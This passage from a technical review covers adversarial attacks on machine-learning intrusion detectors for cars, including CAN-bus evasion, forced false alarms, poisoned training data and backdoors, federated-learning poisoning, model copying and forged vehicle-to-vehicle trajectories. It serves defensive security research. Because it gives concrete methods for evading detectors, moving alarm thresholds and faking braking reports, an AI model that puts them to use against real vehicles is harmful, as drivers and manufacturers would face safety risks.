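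In *Evaluating the Robustness of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems against Evasion Attacks* (2023), Longari, Noseda and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano tried a method that needs no gradient. They flipped each changeable bit of a malicious payload in turn, scored every version on a surrogate, which they call an oracle, and kept the version with the lowest score. They repeated this until the surrogate raised no alarm or the search reached its limit. The method works one frame at a time and takes account of the frames already sent, as an attacker on a live bus would have to. It also works on detectors without a usable gradient, such as a rule that counts how many bits differ between successive payloads.

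In tests of seven detectors on traffic from the Alfa Romeo Giulia in ReCAN, the outcome depended more on the CAN ID than on the type of attack. On an ID with 56 changing bits and smoothly varying sensor readings, an attacker with the target's architecture and training data cut the recall of a small recurrent predictor from 0.75 to 0.25. On an ID whose signals all follow a repeating pattern, the same attacker failed against six of the seven detectors because flipping even a few bits broke the pattern. The recall of the seventh, the bit-counting rule, fell from 0.70 to zero. An average over a whole car can therefore hide a few IDs on which a detector offers almost no protection.

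The study's weakness is that it measures change by the number of flipped bits, an average of one to three per payload. In an eight-bit speed signal with steps of 1 km/h, a single flipped bit can change the speed by as little as 1 km/h or as much as 128 km/h. The later gradient studies measure the change in the decoded signal instead.

### Six detectors under gradient attack

The 2025 study by Longari and colleagues tests the six models compared earlier (the simple autoencoder, CANdito and four predictors) in a grid, using them both as detectors and as the models on which the attacker prepares the frames. The four predictors are short and long versions of an LSTM network and of a GRU network, a lighter kind of recurrent network. The researchers ran all three algorithms on five kinds of inserted attack in ReCAN and two recorded attacks from Car-Hacking.

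Besides recall, they report how much the algorithm changed the frames. For each malicious frame, they take the largest change in any one field, as a fraction of that field's full range, and average these fractions over all frames.

The table gives results on ReCAN for an attacker who knows the architecture, weights and training data. "Direct" means the attacker computed the frames on the target itself and used whichever algorithm worked best. The last column gives CANdito's lowest recall against frames prepared on one of the other five models, which were trained on the same data.

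| Original attack | Long LSTM: recall before and after direct attack | Mean largest change, long LSTM | CANdito: recall before and after direct attack | CANdito: recall after attack through another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random payloads | 0.84 → 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.98 → 0.89 | 0.86 |
| One signal changes gradually to a random value | 0.63 → 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.78 → 0.65 | 0.62 |
| One signal changes gradually to its minimum | 0.56 → 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.78 → 0.72 | 0.69 |
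| Replay in place of genuine frames | 0.26 → 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.36 → 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Replay alongside genuine frames | 0.54 → 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.42 → 0.29 | 0.21 |

Recall fell most on random payloads, from 0.89 to 0.29 for the short LSTM, but the mean largest change was 0.79. That is about 200 km/h in a speed signal that runs from 0 to 255 km/h, so the altered frame has almost nothing in common with the original. This might not matter to an attacker who sends random values to find out how a car reacts, since any strange payload would do, but the result shows little about hiding a particular attack.

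The gradual change is more worrying. It cut the long LSTM's recall from 0.63 to 0.12 with a mean largest change of 0.13, or about 33 km/h in the same speed signal. The detector missed 37 of every 100 malicious frames before any alteration, and the alteration hid about 50 more. An attack success rate that counts every missed frame would be 88 per cent, but the alteration caused little more than half of those misses.

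The study also set the detectors' thresholds low, which raised their recall. On the unaltered gradual changes, only 29 per cent of the short LSTM's alarms were correct. A detector with so many false alarms could not go into a car, and raising its threshold to reduce them would lower recall both before and after the attack. A detector that drivers would tolerate would therefore probably have lower recall under attack than the study reports.

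### CANdito's apparent strength

CANdito held up better than the predictors in most of these tests. Averaged over all attacks and algorithms, its recall under direct attack was 0.71, against 0.45 to 0.49 for the predictors. Longari and colleagues partly attribute this to the predictors' heavy reliance on the last frame received, which often lets the algorithms evade them by moving a signal towards that frame's value. CANdito reconstructs a whole window, in reverse order, and gives the latest frame less weight.

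The last column of the table suggests another explanation. In four of the five attacks, frames prepared on a different model hid more from CANdito than frames computed on CANdito itself. Full knowledge of CANdito can't be a disadvantage, because an attacker who has it can also train a simpler model and use its frames, so the direct attack must have been too weak. The algorithms barely changed the frames when they worked on CANdito (the mean largest change was never above 0.02), presumably because they seldom found an evasive version within the 50 steps the researchers allowed.

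Cerracchio and colleagues had already noticed in 2024 that attacking a complex model directly can be less effective than using an attack prepared on a simpler substitute. In an extreme case from the bit-flipping study, Longari and colleagues attacked CANnolo, a similar autoencoder, on an ID with a single changing bit. The direct attack cut recall from 0.56 to 0.43, while frames prepared on a simple linear predictor cut it to 0.11.

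A tester should therefore attack a detector both directly and through several simpler models, and report the lowest recall for each kind of attack. CANdito's lowest recall is still higher than the long LSTM's in every row of the table, but only narrowly for the two replays. The overall figures of 0.71 and 0.45 to 0.49 are averages over algorithms, so attacks badly suited to a detector raise its score.

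On the Car-Hacking dataset, DeepFool was highly effective, while both BIM variants had no effect. Frames that DeepFool generated using the simple autoencoder cut recall on false engine-speed readings from 1.00 to 0.15 for every detector except CANdito. The mean largest change rounds to zero. Longari and colleagues suspect that the dataset's nearly constant signals make detection easy, and the detectors may have been relying on very small differences.

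These results are hard to interpret because the dataset has known flaws and the paper's discussion contradicts its reported results. According to the discussion, no surrogate evades CANdito on Car-Hacking, but the results for false gear readings show CANdito's recall falling to 0.14. The discussion also says that, for an attacker without the training data, the simple autoencoder works well as a surrogate on gear readings and fails on engine speed, while the tables show the reverse. The Car-Hacking figures shouldn't carry much weight until someone has inspected the altered frames.

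### Transfer between models

The toy detector shows why an attack on one model can work on another. Suppose the attacker doesn't know the true score, $2a - b$, but has a surrogate that computes $1.2a - 0.3b$. The surrogate's weights are wrong but have the right signs. FGSM uses only the signs, so it produces the same message, (0.4, 0.4), and the attack transfers. If the surrogate has the wrong sign for $b$, FGSM lowers both features to give (0.4, 0), which scores 0.8 on the real detector and raises an alarm. If it has the wrong sign for $a$, FGSM gives (0.8, 0.4). This scores 1.2, higher than the original message, so the attack becomes easier to detect.

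In the 2025 tests, attacks prepared on a surrogate model worked but were much weaker than direct attacks. L2 BIM cut recall by an average of 20 percentage points when Longari and colleagues applied it directly to the target. It cut recall by 6 points when they used a surrogate trained on the target's training data, and by 5 when the surrogate was trained on other data from the same car. Predictors made the best surrogates on average, and CANdito the worst. On random payloads, DeepFool frames prepared on a long LSTM trained on separate data still cut recall by 19 to 27 points for every detector except CANdito, which lost 4.

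The largest loss on ReCAN for an attacker without the target's training data was 43 points, when a simple autoencoder surrogate cut another simple autoencoder's recall on changes to the minimum from 0.52 to 0.08. In the same test, a long LSTM surrogate cut the long LSTM's recall by 42 points but that of the other three predictors by only 18 to 21. The largest losses therefore occurred when the surrogate and target shared an architecture, although the researchers conclude that this brings no noticeable advantage if the training data is different. Their conclusion does hold for changes to a random value, where the long LSTM surrogate cut the recall of both LSTM detectors by about 17 points.

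Some altered attacks became easier to detect, as in the toy case. The simple autoencoder, which cannot detect unaltered replayed frames, detected up to 7 per cent of the replays sent alongside genuine traffic after the algorithms altered them, because their payloads no longer matched any that an ECU had sent.

Other rises in detection rate are more suspicious. When decay BIM prepared changes to the minimum on CANdito, with the same training data, the predictors' detection rates rose by 12 to 17 points, although the mean largest change rounds to zero. Frames that hardly changed should not become so much easier to detect, so the baseline and the attack may have run on different test data. The 43-point loss comes from the same set of results, so it also needs confirmation.

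The two studies from Milan use "grey-box" for different kinds of knowledge, but their results agree. The 2023 grey-box attacker knew the target's architecture but had different training data, while the 2025 one had the target's training data but didn't know its architecture. Each did about as well as an attacker with neither. Apparently the attacker gains most from having both, or the trained weights that result from them. The 2023 attackers also had data from the target's own car, so neither study tests whether attacks transfer from one car to another.

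### Whether the altered attack still works

An evasive message is a successful attack only if it still does harm. In the toy case, if $a$ is a false braking demand and the brakes respond only when $a$ is at least 0.5, the evasive message (0.4, 0.4) passes the detector but has no effect on the brakes.

The detector is still unsafe, because the message (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5, raises no alarm and operates the brakes. The attacker needs a larger budget to reach this message, since $b$ must change by 0.3. FGSM with that budget would miss it and return the harmless (0.3, 0.5), because FGSM lowers the score as far as it can, whatever the effect on the car. A tester should therefore make harm a constraint in the optimisation problem, for example by keeping $a$ at 0.5 or above.

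Longari and colleagues plotted the original attack, the altered attack and the genuine signal together. In some of their examples, the altered sequence evaded detection completely and kept the shape of the original attack. These sequences tended to stay near the normal signal and had few abrupt changes. In other examples, the algorithm found evasive versions of only some frames, and most of those had values far from the ones the attacker wanted.

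The gradual changes often lost their effect because these attacks falsify one signal and replay the others in the payload. The detector has learned how the signals relate to one another, so the gradient pushes the false signal towards the value that fits the rest, which is roughly what the silenced ECU would have sent. In one example with L2 BIM, a whole sequence evaded a short GRU predictor this way and was almost identical to normal traffic. DeepFool found no evasive frame for the same sequence.

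The plots are selected examples and don't show what share of the evasive frames remained harmful. The fall from 0.63 to 0.12 on gradual changes is therefore an upper limit on what the attacker gained with this algorithm, and a large part of it may come from frames that would have had no effect. A search that took harm into account might do better or worse.

Sequences prepared in advance were practical mainly for two of the 12 IDs. They worked reliably on the other ten only when recent traffic was nearly identical to the traffic the attacker had computed them for. This test excluded CANdito because too few sequences evaded it completely. Nobody outside the manufacturer knows what the two vulnerable IDs control, so the risk could be trivial or serious.

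### Forced false alarms

None of these experiments altered normal traffic, so they did not test forced false alarms. An attacker would force one by the same method, but with the sign of each change reversed. For example, a harmless message (0.3, 0.3) scores 0.3 on the toy detector. Raising $a$ by 0.1 and lowering $b$ by 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.2), which scores 0.6 and raises an alarm.

Aloraini and Javed (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks in Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested this at Cardiff University on the Car-Hacking dataset. They trained five classifiers to sort frames into normal traffic and four kinds of attack. Their attacker had full access to the models and the data but could change only the payload bytes. They altered all 14.2 million normal frames with FGSM, BIM, PGD and a fourth method designed for decision trees. The fourth method follows the tree's branches to an outcome with a different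 label and changes the bytes that those branches test. They ran each method with budgets of 1 and 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Model | False alarms on 4.27 million unaltered test frames | Altered normal frames that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1 | 89% |
| Extra trees | 0 | 75% |
| Random forest | 0 | 66% |
| XGBoost | 0 | 49% |
| Neural network | 243 | 39% |

The neural network had by far the most false alarms in normal use and the fewest under attack. A low false-alarm rate on recorded traffic therefore doesn't show that a detector will resist forced alarms. The decision tree raised only one false alarm in more than four million frames of normal use, but it raised false alarms on nearly nine in ten altered frames.

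The percentages are less certain than the ranking, because the altered frames include the classifiers' training frames and the dataset is the weakest of the three public ones. The iterative methods moved in steps of 0.1, so a tester who repeats the experiment should round each byte before counting a success. The tester should also check that no change falls beyond the frame's actual length. For the decision-tree method, the tester should check the budget separately, because the nearest outcome with a different label may be much more than 5 away.

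Aloraini and Javed found FGSM and BIM more effective on the neural network and XGBoost than on the other models. They attribute the XGBoost result to its gradient-based training. This explanation isn't convincing, since the trained model is still a set of trees whose output changes in jumps and has zero gradient almost everywhere. It seems more plausible that adversarial examples made for the neural network also worked on XGBoost. In either case, a tree model's lack of a useful gradient does not protect it, as the method designed for trees was the more effective one on the decision tree, random forest and extra trees.

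The altered frames may not have been harmless. A change of 5 in the upper byte of a 16-bit speed signal with steps of 0.01 km/h shifts the reading by 12.8 km/h, and a detector might well be right to raise an alarm at such a frame. A test of forced false alarms should therefore define "harmless" by physical effect and count only frames that meet that definition. A test of evasion needs a similar definition of "harmful". Hossain and Moriano (2026) later tested the same five kinds of model with attacks aimed at causing both missed intrusions and false alarms.

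An attacker without access to the model would have to prepare the frames on a surrogate. Training a supervised surrogate requires examples of attacks as well as recorded normal traffic, and most attacks are hard to produce without knowing what the payloads mean. Flooding is an exception, since anyone can use software to add frames with ID 0 to a recording. But a surrogate trained on floods would learn a boundary between normal traffic and floods, which may be quite different from the boundary a detector uses to identify false gear readings.

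Slightly altering normal frames to force a false alarm is useful mainly to an attacker who wants people to stop believing the detector. An attacker who only wants an alarm can flood the bus, which requires no gradients. But a flood is a real attack and leaves plain evidence, so the alarm is correct and an investigator can trace the cause. With slightly altered frames, the car works normally and simple rules on timing and range find no fault, so the obvious conclusion is that the detector is unreliable.

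### What happens after the alarm

Aloraini and Javed argue that forced false alarms could endanger lives by making the vehicle respond inappropriately. However, their success rates measure how often an attack changes the detector's classification, while the harm depends on what the car or the manufacturer does with an alarm.

If the detector only writes alarms to a log, an attacker can use forced alarms to erase evidence, though not to affect the car. If the log holds 10,000 entries and overwrites the oldest first, an attacker who forces 50 alarms a second replaces every entry in 200 seconds, including any record of how the intrusion began. Storing repeated alarms as a single entry with a count would largely solve this.

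If the alarms go to analysts, their time limits how many can be examined. An analyst who needs 15 minutes per alarm can examine 32 in an eight-hour day, so 100 compromised cars that each send one false alarm a day would occupy more than three analysts. The manufacturer can hire more analysts, examine only a sample of the alarms or raise the alarm threshold. Sampling and raising the threshold both help an attacker who plans a real intrusion later.

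Blocking is the most dangerous response, but the danger depends on how the detector processes frames. A gateway that checks every frame separately and discards only the ones it flags would mostly discard the attacker's own altered frames, so the car would lose little genuine data. CANdito processes 40 frames of one ID at a time, so a single altered frame could cause 39 genuine ones to be discarded too, or about 0.4 seconds of data for an ID sent every 10 milliseconds. In a predictor, the altered frame stays in the input for the next 39 forecasts and can make genuine frames look wrong.

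Blocking an entire ID after an alarm is even worse, because the attacker then needs only one altered frame to cut off every message from a working ECU behind the gateway. Without the detector, the attacker would need a suspension attack to achieve the same result, which takes much more skill.

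## Poisoned training data, backdoors and copied models

Evasion and forced false alarms work even on a correctly built detector. An attacker can also interfere earlier, while the manufacturer is collecting data or training the model, and the next update then delivers the fault to every car.

### From test drive to update

Suppose a manufacturer trains a payload detector on traffic from its own test drives and traffic that customers' cars upload. Staff label the recordings, a server trains the model, an engineer sets the threshold, and the fleet receives the detector as an over-the-air update.

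| Step | What an attacker could corrupt | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test drives | Frames on the bus during recording | A device or compromised ECU in the test car |
| Fleet uploads | Recordings from customers' cars | One compromised car, or the means to upload in its name |
| Labelling | The labels | A contractor's account, or a public dataset that the developers download |
| Training | Data, code or weights | The training server, or a software library it uses |
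| Threshold setting | Calibration recordings, or the threshold itself | The same as for fleet uploads, or the release system |
| Over-the-air update | Weights, threshold or feature settings | The update server, and the signing key if there is one |

Fleet uploads are probably the easiest step for an attacker to reach, since anyone can buy a car and attach a device to its bus. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* that an attacker could also publish a poisoned dataset on a site such as Kaggle or bribe a labelling service.

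Attackers can poison voltage data as well as payloads. Some detectors recognise each ECU by the voltage pattern of its frames. The survey *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025) lists an attack that distorts voltages to corrupt the data used to learn these patterns.

The basic countermeasure is data provenance, a record of which car each recording came from, when, with which software, and who labelled it. If every car signs its uploads, an outsider can't upload recordings in a car's name. However, a car signs whatever it records from the bus, so a compromised car will upload the attacker's frames with a valid signature. If a car later turns out to be compromised, the manufacturer can delete its recordings and retrain the model.

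### How 50 windows can move a threshold

Suppose a detector scores windows of 40 frames and an engineer sets its alarm threshold at the 99.9th percentile of 10,000 clean windows, so about 10 of them score above it. If an attacker adds 50 windows that score higher than all the clean ones, the 99.9th percentile of the resulting 10,050 still leaves about 10 above the threshold, but all of these are planted. The other 40 planted windows fall below the threshold, so most similar windows will raise no alarm in the field.

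For an ID sent every 10 milliseconds, the 50 windows are 20 seconds of traffic in just over an hour of recording. Five planted windows would achieve little, because the top 10 would still include five clean ones and the threshold would stay within the range of clean scores. With a higher percentile, the attacker needs fewer planted windows. At the 99.99th percentile, which CANet used, only one window in 10,000 lies above the threshold, so two planted windows are enough.

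This assumes the model gives the planted windows high scores. If the training data also contained them, the model may have learned to reconstruct them, and similar attacks would then score low even with the threshold unchanged.

Recording which car each training window came from makes it possible to cap each car's contribution. If no car may supply more than 10 windows, an attacker needs five cars to plant 50. That is a real obstacle for a thief, but not for someone who can compromise cars remotely.

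A stronger remedy is to set the threshold only on a held-out trusted set, which the manufacturer's staff record in cars with known software and never mix with fleet data. Such a set will be small and lack variety. With 10,000 windows, the threshold depends on the 10 highest-scoring ones, so by chance alone the true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.04 to 0.16 per cent. Customers who tow trailers or drive on ice may see more alarms than that if the recordings include neither.

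Outlier filtering keeps the fleet data but discards suspicious items. Deleting the 50 highest-scoring windows would undo the attack in the example. But if there had been no attack, it would delete 50 legitimate windows, probably from rare events such as emergency braking. About 60 of the original 10,000 windows would then exceed the new, lower threshold instead of 10, so false alarms would be about six times as frequent.

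Filters that use labels have a similar drawback. Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, tested one on simulated messages in which cars broadcast their position and speed to each other. The attacker had relabelled malicious messages as benign. The filter sorts the messages into two clusters and rejects any message labelled benign that lies closer to the malicious cluster. It caught 78 per cent of the poisoned messages and wrongly rejected 27 per cent of the benign ones. Of the 1,582 messages, 443 were poisoned, so the filter discarded roughly 308 sound messages to remove 346 poisoned ones. This version also used the true labels from before the attack, which a manufacturer may not have. Even so, the filter improved the detection of malicious messages by an average of 23 per cent.

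### Detectors that keep learning

A detector that updates itself in the field gives the attacker more time. Suppose a detector learns the usual difference between the reported road speed and the speed calculated from the wheels. The learned difference starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when the measured difference is more than 4 km/h away from it. After each day's driving, the detector averages the measured differences that raised no alarm and moves the learned difference a quarter of the way towards that average.

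An attacker who has silenced the road-speed ECU sends readings exactly 4 km/h away from the learned value. None of these readings raises an alarm, and the learned value moves by 1 km/h a day. After 16 days it has moved by 16 km/h, so a reading that is wrong by 20 km/h passes as normal.

Genuine readings limit how far the attacker can shift the learned value. If the attacker falsifies a tenth of each day's readings, the learned value never exceeds about 0.4 km/h. If the attacker falsifies more than half, it eventually passes 4 km/h, and the genuine readings start to raise alarms. The detector then stops learning from them, so nothing limits the drift. Learning on a server from many cars is therefore safer than learning in each car separately, because one attacker controls a much smaller share of the data.

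The manufacturer should limit the total change since the last approved version, because this attack never moves the value by more than 1 km/h a day and a limit on the daily change would not stop it. The manufacturer should also run every new version on the same trusted set. However, normal traffic changes too, for instance after a software update to another ECU, so somebody has to decide which changes are legitimate.

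Gradual poisoning can also create a backdoor. Another survey, *Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (2021), describes an attack that did this to a detector for internet-connected devices by putting small amounts of malicious traffic in its training data.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

A tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger sees nothing wrong with the model. Høyheim and colleagues demonstrated this on records of traffic in a simulated office network, not in a car. Their trigger used the time-to-live field, a counter in every internet packet. The field's highest value in each record was normally between 62 and 64, and the trigger raised it to 66. They planted the trigger in 1 per cent of the data and labelled those records benign. In another test, the trigger also set the lowest value to 61.

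| Trigger | Test data | Accuracy | Recall | Recall after removing the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Clean | 99.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| One feature | With trigger | 97.8% | 5.2% | 90.9% |
| Two features | Clean | 99.4% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Two features | With trigger | 97.7% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

Accuracy stayed near 98 per cent even when every test record contained the trigger, because so few records were malicious. A tester who measured recall would have noticed the backdoor immediately, but only if they had tried the trigger value.

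On a CAN bus, the trigger could be a value in an unused byte. If that byte is always zero in recorded traffic, replaying the recordings will never set off the backdoor. If testers filled unused bytes with random values, one frame in 256 would contain a one-byte trigger, but only one in 16.8 million would contain a three-byte trigger. It is much easier to leave constant bytes out of the model's input and have a simple rule raise an alarm when they change.

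That precaution fails if the trigger is an ordinary value of a signal the model needs. Demir and colleagues used the position (0, 0), which lies inside their simulated area. After they poisoned 3 per cent of one car's training data, its detector missed 83 per cent of malicious messages with that position. It missed 31 per cent of other malicious messages, up from 27 per cent before the attack, a rise that a tester could easily take for chance variation. The 83 per cent figure is uncertain because the attack's success did not rise steadily with the amount of poisoned data. Poisoning 2 per cent of the data hid 38 per cent of the messages with that position, but poisoning 2.5 per cent hid only 26 per cent.

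An attacker may not need to change any labels. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *PCAP-Backdoor*, inserted bursts of extra packets into benign traffic, usually from a single device, in recordings from industrial and household networks. The detectors learned to treat the burst as a sign of normal traffic. With 2 per cent of the training data modified, 39 to 98 per cent of malicious traffic containing the burst passed as benign, depending on the type of attack. This is worrying for CAN detectors because many train only on normal traffic.

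### Scanning for backdoors

Høyheim and colleagues also developed a scan that calculates how much each input feature contributed to each "benign" verdict, groups verdicts with similar contributions, and compares the groups. In the one-feature test, one group consisted of 3,233 records that all had a time-to-live of 66. After the researchers zeroed the weights through which that feature mainly acted in this group, recall on triggered traffic recovered almost completely, as the table shows.

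The scan needs data that contains the trigger, so it can't check a model bought from a supplier who keeps the training data. It also can't distinguish a backdoor from a genuine but odd correlation, so an analyst has to decide which it is. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and the two-feature trigger already stood out less clearly than the one-feature trigger.

Chathoth and Lee tried a related scan, activation clustering, which groups inputs by their effect on the network's last hidden layer. It failed to separate the triggered traffic from the rest, possibly because their bursts change many traffic statistics only slightly. The other scan may have succeeded because the time-to-live trigger is a single value that never occurs otherwise.

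Claims about backdoor defences in general deserve caution. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on such defences. About 73 per cent of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images. Only 58 per cent of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, and about 5 per cent reported how long the defence takes to run.

The reviewers then tested 15 defences themselves, again only on images. An outlier filter called Spectral Signatures kept accuracy fairly high on CIFAR-100, a set with 100 classes, but the backdoor attack still succeeded 41 per cent of the time with 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned, and 95 per cent of the time with 20 per cent poisoned. Metasift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, a much larger collection, but on CIFAR-100 it reduced the model's accuracy to about 13 per cent even without an attack.

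Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that tuning might have improved the results. But a developer who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor can't easily tell which settings would work best. Before using such a defence on a vehicle detector, developers should therefore plant several kinds of backdoor in copies of that detector and measure how many the defence removes. They should also run the defence on a clean copy to measure how much it lowers recall.

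### Federated training and dishonest cars

In federated learning, each car trains the model on its own network traffic and sends a server only the resulting changes to the weights, called an update. The server averages the updates and returns a new model. This saves bandwidth and keeps the traffic data private, but the manufacturer can no longer inspect that data.

A dishonest participant can flip the labels in its training data. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a study of image classifiers, points out that this takes no knowledge of the model's design or the other participants' data. A dishonest participant can also falsify its update directly. *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (2021) describes clients that multiply their updates by a negative factor large enough to reverse the average. If one client in five is dishonest, the factor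 is −9, because four honest updates of 1 and one of −9 add up to −5, an average of −1. With two dishonest clients, the factor is −4.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation that extreme values cannot dominate. The median takes the middle value for each weight. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. This invented example shows the updates to a single weight:

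| Dishonest clients | Updates from five clients | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.104 | 0.10 | 0.103 |
| 1 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, −0.90 | −0.096 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, −0.40, −0.40 | −0.096 | 0.09 | −0.067 |

The trimmed mean fails with two dishonest clients because it discards only one value at each end. The median still works with two, but with three the middle value would come from a dishonest client. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes a server that excludes updates far from the majority, but acknowledges that a large enough group of compromised cars would defeat this method too.

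A careful attacker can also stay close to the honest values. In the row with one dishonest client, sending 0.20 instead of −0.90 moves the median from 0.10 to 0.11. The shift is small, but the attacker can repeat it for every weight in every round. Robust aggregation also ignores honest cars with unusual traffic, so the detector their drivers get may suit other cars but not theirs.

In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025) trained detectors in 94 cars, using simulated messages between cars rather than CAN traffic. Each car averaged its model with those of its neighbours, without a central server. Average accuracy was 0.68 when each car trained alone and 0.80 when they shared models. Flipping all the training labels in 25 cars reduced the shared accuracy to 0.74. With 47 cars poisoned, it fell to 0.66, slightly below that of unpoisoned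 cars training alone, and with 70 it fell to 0.53. The researchers poisoned the cars that had performed best alone, which a real attacker might not be able to identify.

Sharing did dilute the backdoor with the position trigger. When 10 cars had poisoned data, the detectors missed just over 20 per cent of triggered messages on average, and they missed 90 per cent only when 70 cars were poisoned. A car that trains alone is far easier to corrupt, but the damage stays in that car. To remove the poison, the researchers discarded messages whose positions were far from the median, which improved detection by about 38 per cent. However, they already knew that the trigger was in the position, and a defender wouldn't know that.

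In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) attacked a similar system without changing labels. In each compromised car, they took 10 per cent of the benign messages and overwrote the most informative features with extreme values typical of malicious messages. As they compromised more cars, accuracy on clean messages hardly changed, but more malicious messages with those values passed as benign.

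Their defence looks for messages labelled benign that resemble malicious ones, and relabels or removes them before training. It kept the attack's success low, but it runs inside each car, so an attacker who controls the car's software, and not just its data, could skip it. One of its five tests looks for near-identical messages, which this attack produces because it writes the same values every time. An attacker who varied the values slightly would probably evade that test.

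Monitoring the accuracy of each participant's own model may help identify an attacker. In *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026), one of three clients flipped 60 per cent of its labels, and its own model's accuracy fell from 99.96 to 84.33 per cent, while the combined model remained stable. *BRFID* suggests using such a drop to identify the attacker. The data came from ordinary computer networks, and the combined model pooled decision trees instead of averaging weights, so its stability may not carry over to neural networks. The server would also have to measure each client's accuracy itself on trusted data, because a dishonest client could report a false figure. This check would miss a backdoor, which would not cause such a drop.

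### Signed updates and copied models

A digital signature lets a car check that a model came from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it since. The signature should cover the weights, threshold, feature settings and version number together, and the car should reject any version older than one it has already accepted. Otherwise an attacker could pair a genuine model with a higher threshold, or reinstall an old model with a known weakness.

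A signature can't show that a model is sound, because the manufacturer will also sign a model that was poisoned during training. *Statistical Detection of Adversarial examples in Blockchain-based Federated Forest* (Aliyu, van Engelenburg and colleagues, 2022) describes a CAN detector with a similar limit. Each car trains part of a random forest and records a hash, a short fingerprint of that part, on a blockchain. This makes later tampering detectable, but a car that trained on bad data will still record a valid hash. The researchers call this partial protection against poisoning.

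Signing also doesn't keep the weights secret. An attacker who owns one car could try to read them from the gateway's memory chip, through a debugging port or from an intercepted update. Encrypted storage and locked ports make this harder but don't rule it out, because the gateway has to decrypt the weights to use them.

An attacker can also copy a detector by imitating its answers. The toy detector from the discussion of evasion raises an alarm when $2a - b$ is above 0.5. An attacker who sees only whether there is an alarm can find that alarms start when $a$ passes 0.35 if $b$ is fixed at 0.2, and when $a$ passes 0.45 if $b$ is fixed at 0.4. The boundary is a straight line, so these two points define it. Finding each point by repeated halving takes about eight queries for an eight-bit value, so about 16 queries are enough to copy the detector. A neural network's boundary is far more complicated,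 but the attacker only needs to copy the part near the intended attack.

Hiding the detector's answers makes this kind of copying harder, but it doesn't stop an attacker from training a surrogate on recorded traffic.

Even a rough copy of a model makes evasion easier. Aliyu and colleagues prepared altered inputs on models of a different type from their target, and in the worst cases the target's accuracy fell from over 97 per cent to 20 per cent. The exact weights are even more useful, because the attacker can prepare the inputs on the target model itself. A manufacturer that learns of a theft can retrain and replace the model, but the stolen copy will still be a good surrogate for the new model if the training data and design are similar.

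## Detectors for vehicle-to-vehicle messages and fleet monitoring

Machine learning also protects vehicles in two ways outside the CAN bus. Misbehaviour detection checks whether the positions and speeds that other vehicles report by radio are plausible. In the manufacturer's security operations centre, analysts use models to rank alerts from the whole fleet. In both cases, an attacker can write part of the detector's input without altering the model or its training data.

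### Why a signed message can still be false

A connected vehicle broadcasts its position, speed, acceleration and heading about every 100 milliseconds. Nearby vehicles use these messages to warn their drivers of a possible collision, even when a lorry blocks the view. The sender signs each message with a key certified by an authority, which keeps outsiders from sending false ones. However, as Shahriar, Ansari and colleagues point out in *VEHIGAN*, a signature confirms where a message came from, not that its content is true. The owner of a certified car, or malware inside it, can still sign a false position. For example, an attacker driving straight ahead could report a sharp turn and trigger a false collision warning in a car in the next lane.

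A misbehaviour detector runs in the receiving car or in a roadside unit. When it flags a sender, it forwards the suspicious messages to a misbehaviour authority, which can revoke the sender's certificates. Because the messages are signed, nobody can fabricate such evidence against another car without that car's signing keys.

### What the models check

The fields in a vehicle's messages have to agree with each other. A car that reports 20 metres per second should move 2 metres between messages, so a jump of 7 metres means that either the position or the speed is wrong. VehiGAN, the detector of Shahriar and colleagues, splits each quantity into components along two map axes so that a model can compare them. Along the x-axis, for instance:

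$$\Delta x \approx v_x\,\Delta t, \qquad \Delta v_x \approx a_x\,\Delta t$$

The second relation holds only while the car drives straight. The paper's relations for heading and yaw rate (how fast the heading changes) pair the wrong components, so anyone who wants to turn the paper's relations into fixed rules should derive them again. The error matters less for a trained model, which receives both components and learns the relation from data.

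VehiGAN trains two networks against each other: a generator that produces imitation messages and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. After training, the discriminator alone serves as the detector. It takes in 12 features from the last ten messages, which span about one second. The researchers trained 60 pairs of networks on a million honest messages from simulated traffic in Boston, then averaged the scores of the best discriminators.

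They tested the result on 35 kinds of false message and reported the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector scores a random false sample higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. VehiGAN with ten discriminators averaged 0.89. It beat every other type of detector on only seven of the 35 kinds. The paper emphasises that it did best on 20, but most of those are ties. An ordinary autoencoder averaged 0.93 with the same features and 0.66 with the raw message fields, so the choice of features seems to have mattered more than the choice of model.

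### Shaping a false trajectory

Every detector in that comparison failed on the simplest kind of false report, a constant position offset, with scores between 0.48 and 0.53. If a car adds 3.5 metres to every position it reports, its reported speed still matches its movement between messages, but it appears to be in the next lane. Shahriar and colleagues suggest comparing positions with a map, which would expose a car reported in a field but not one reported in the wrong lane of a road.

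A more ambitious attacker can calculate a false trajectory that obeys the equations of motion. Suppose the attacker drives at a steady 20 metres per second but reports braking at 6 metres per second squared. After two seconds, the reported speed is 8 metres per second and the reported position is 12 metres behind the real car. The messages all agree with each other, and the driver behind may brake hard for no reason.

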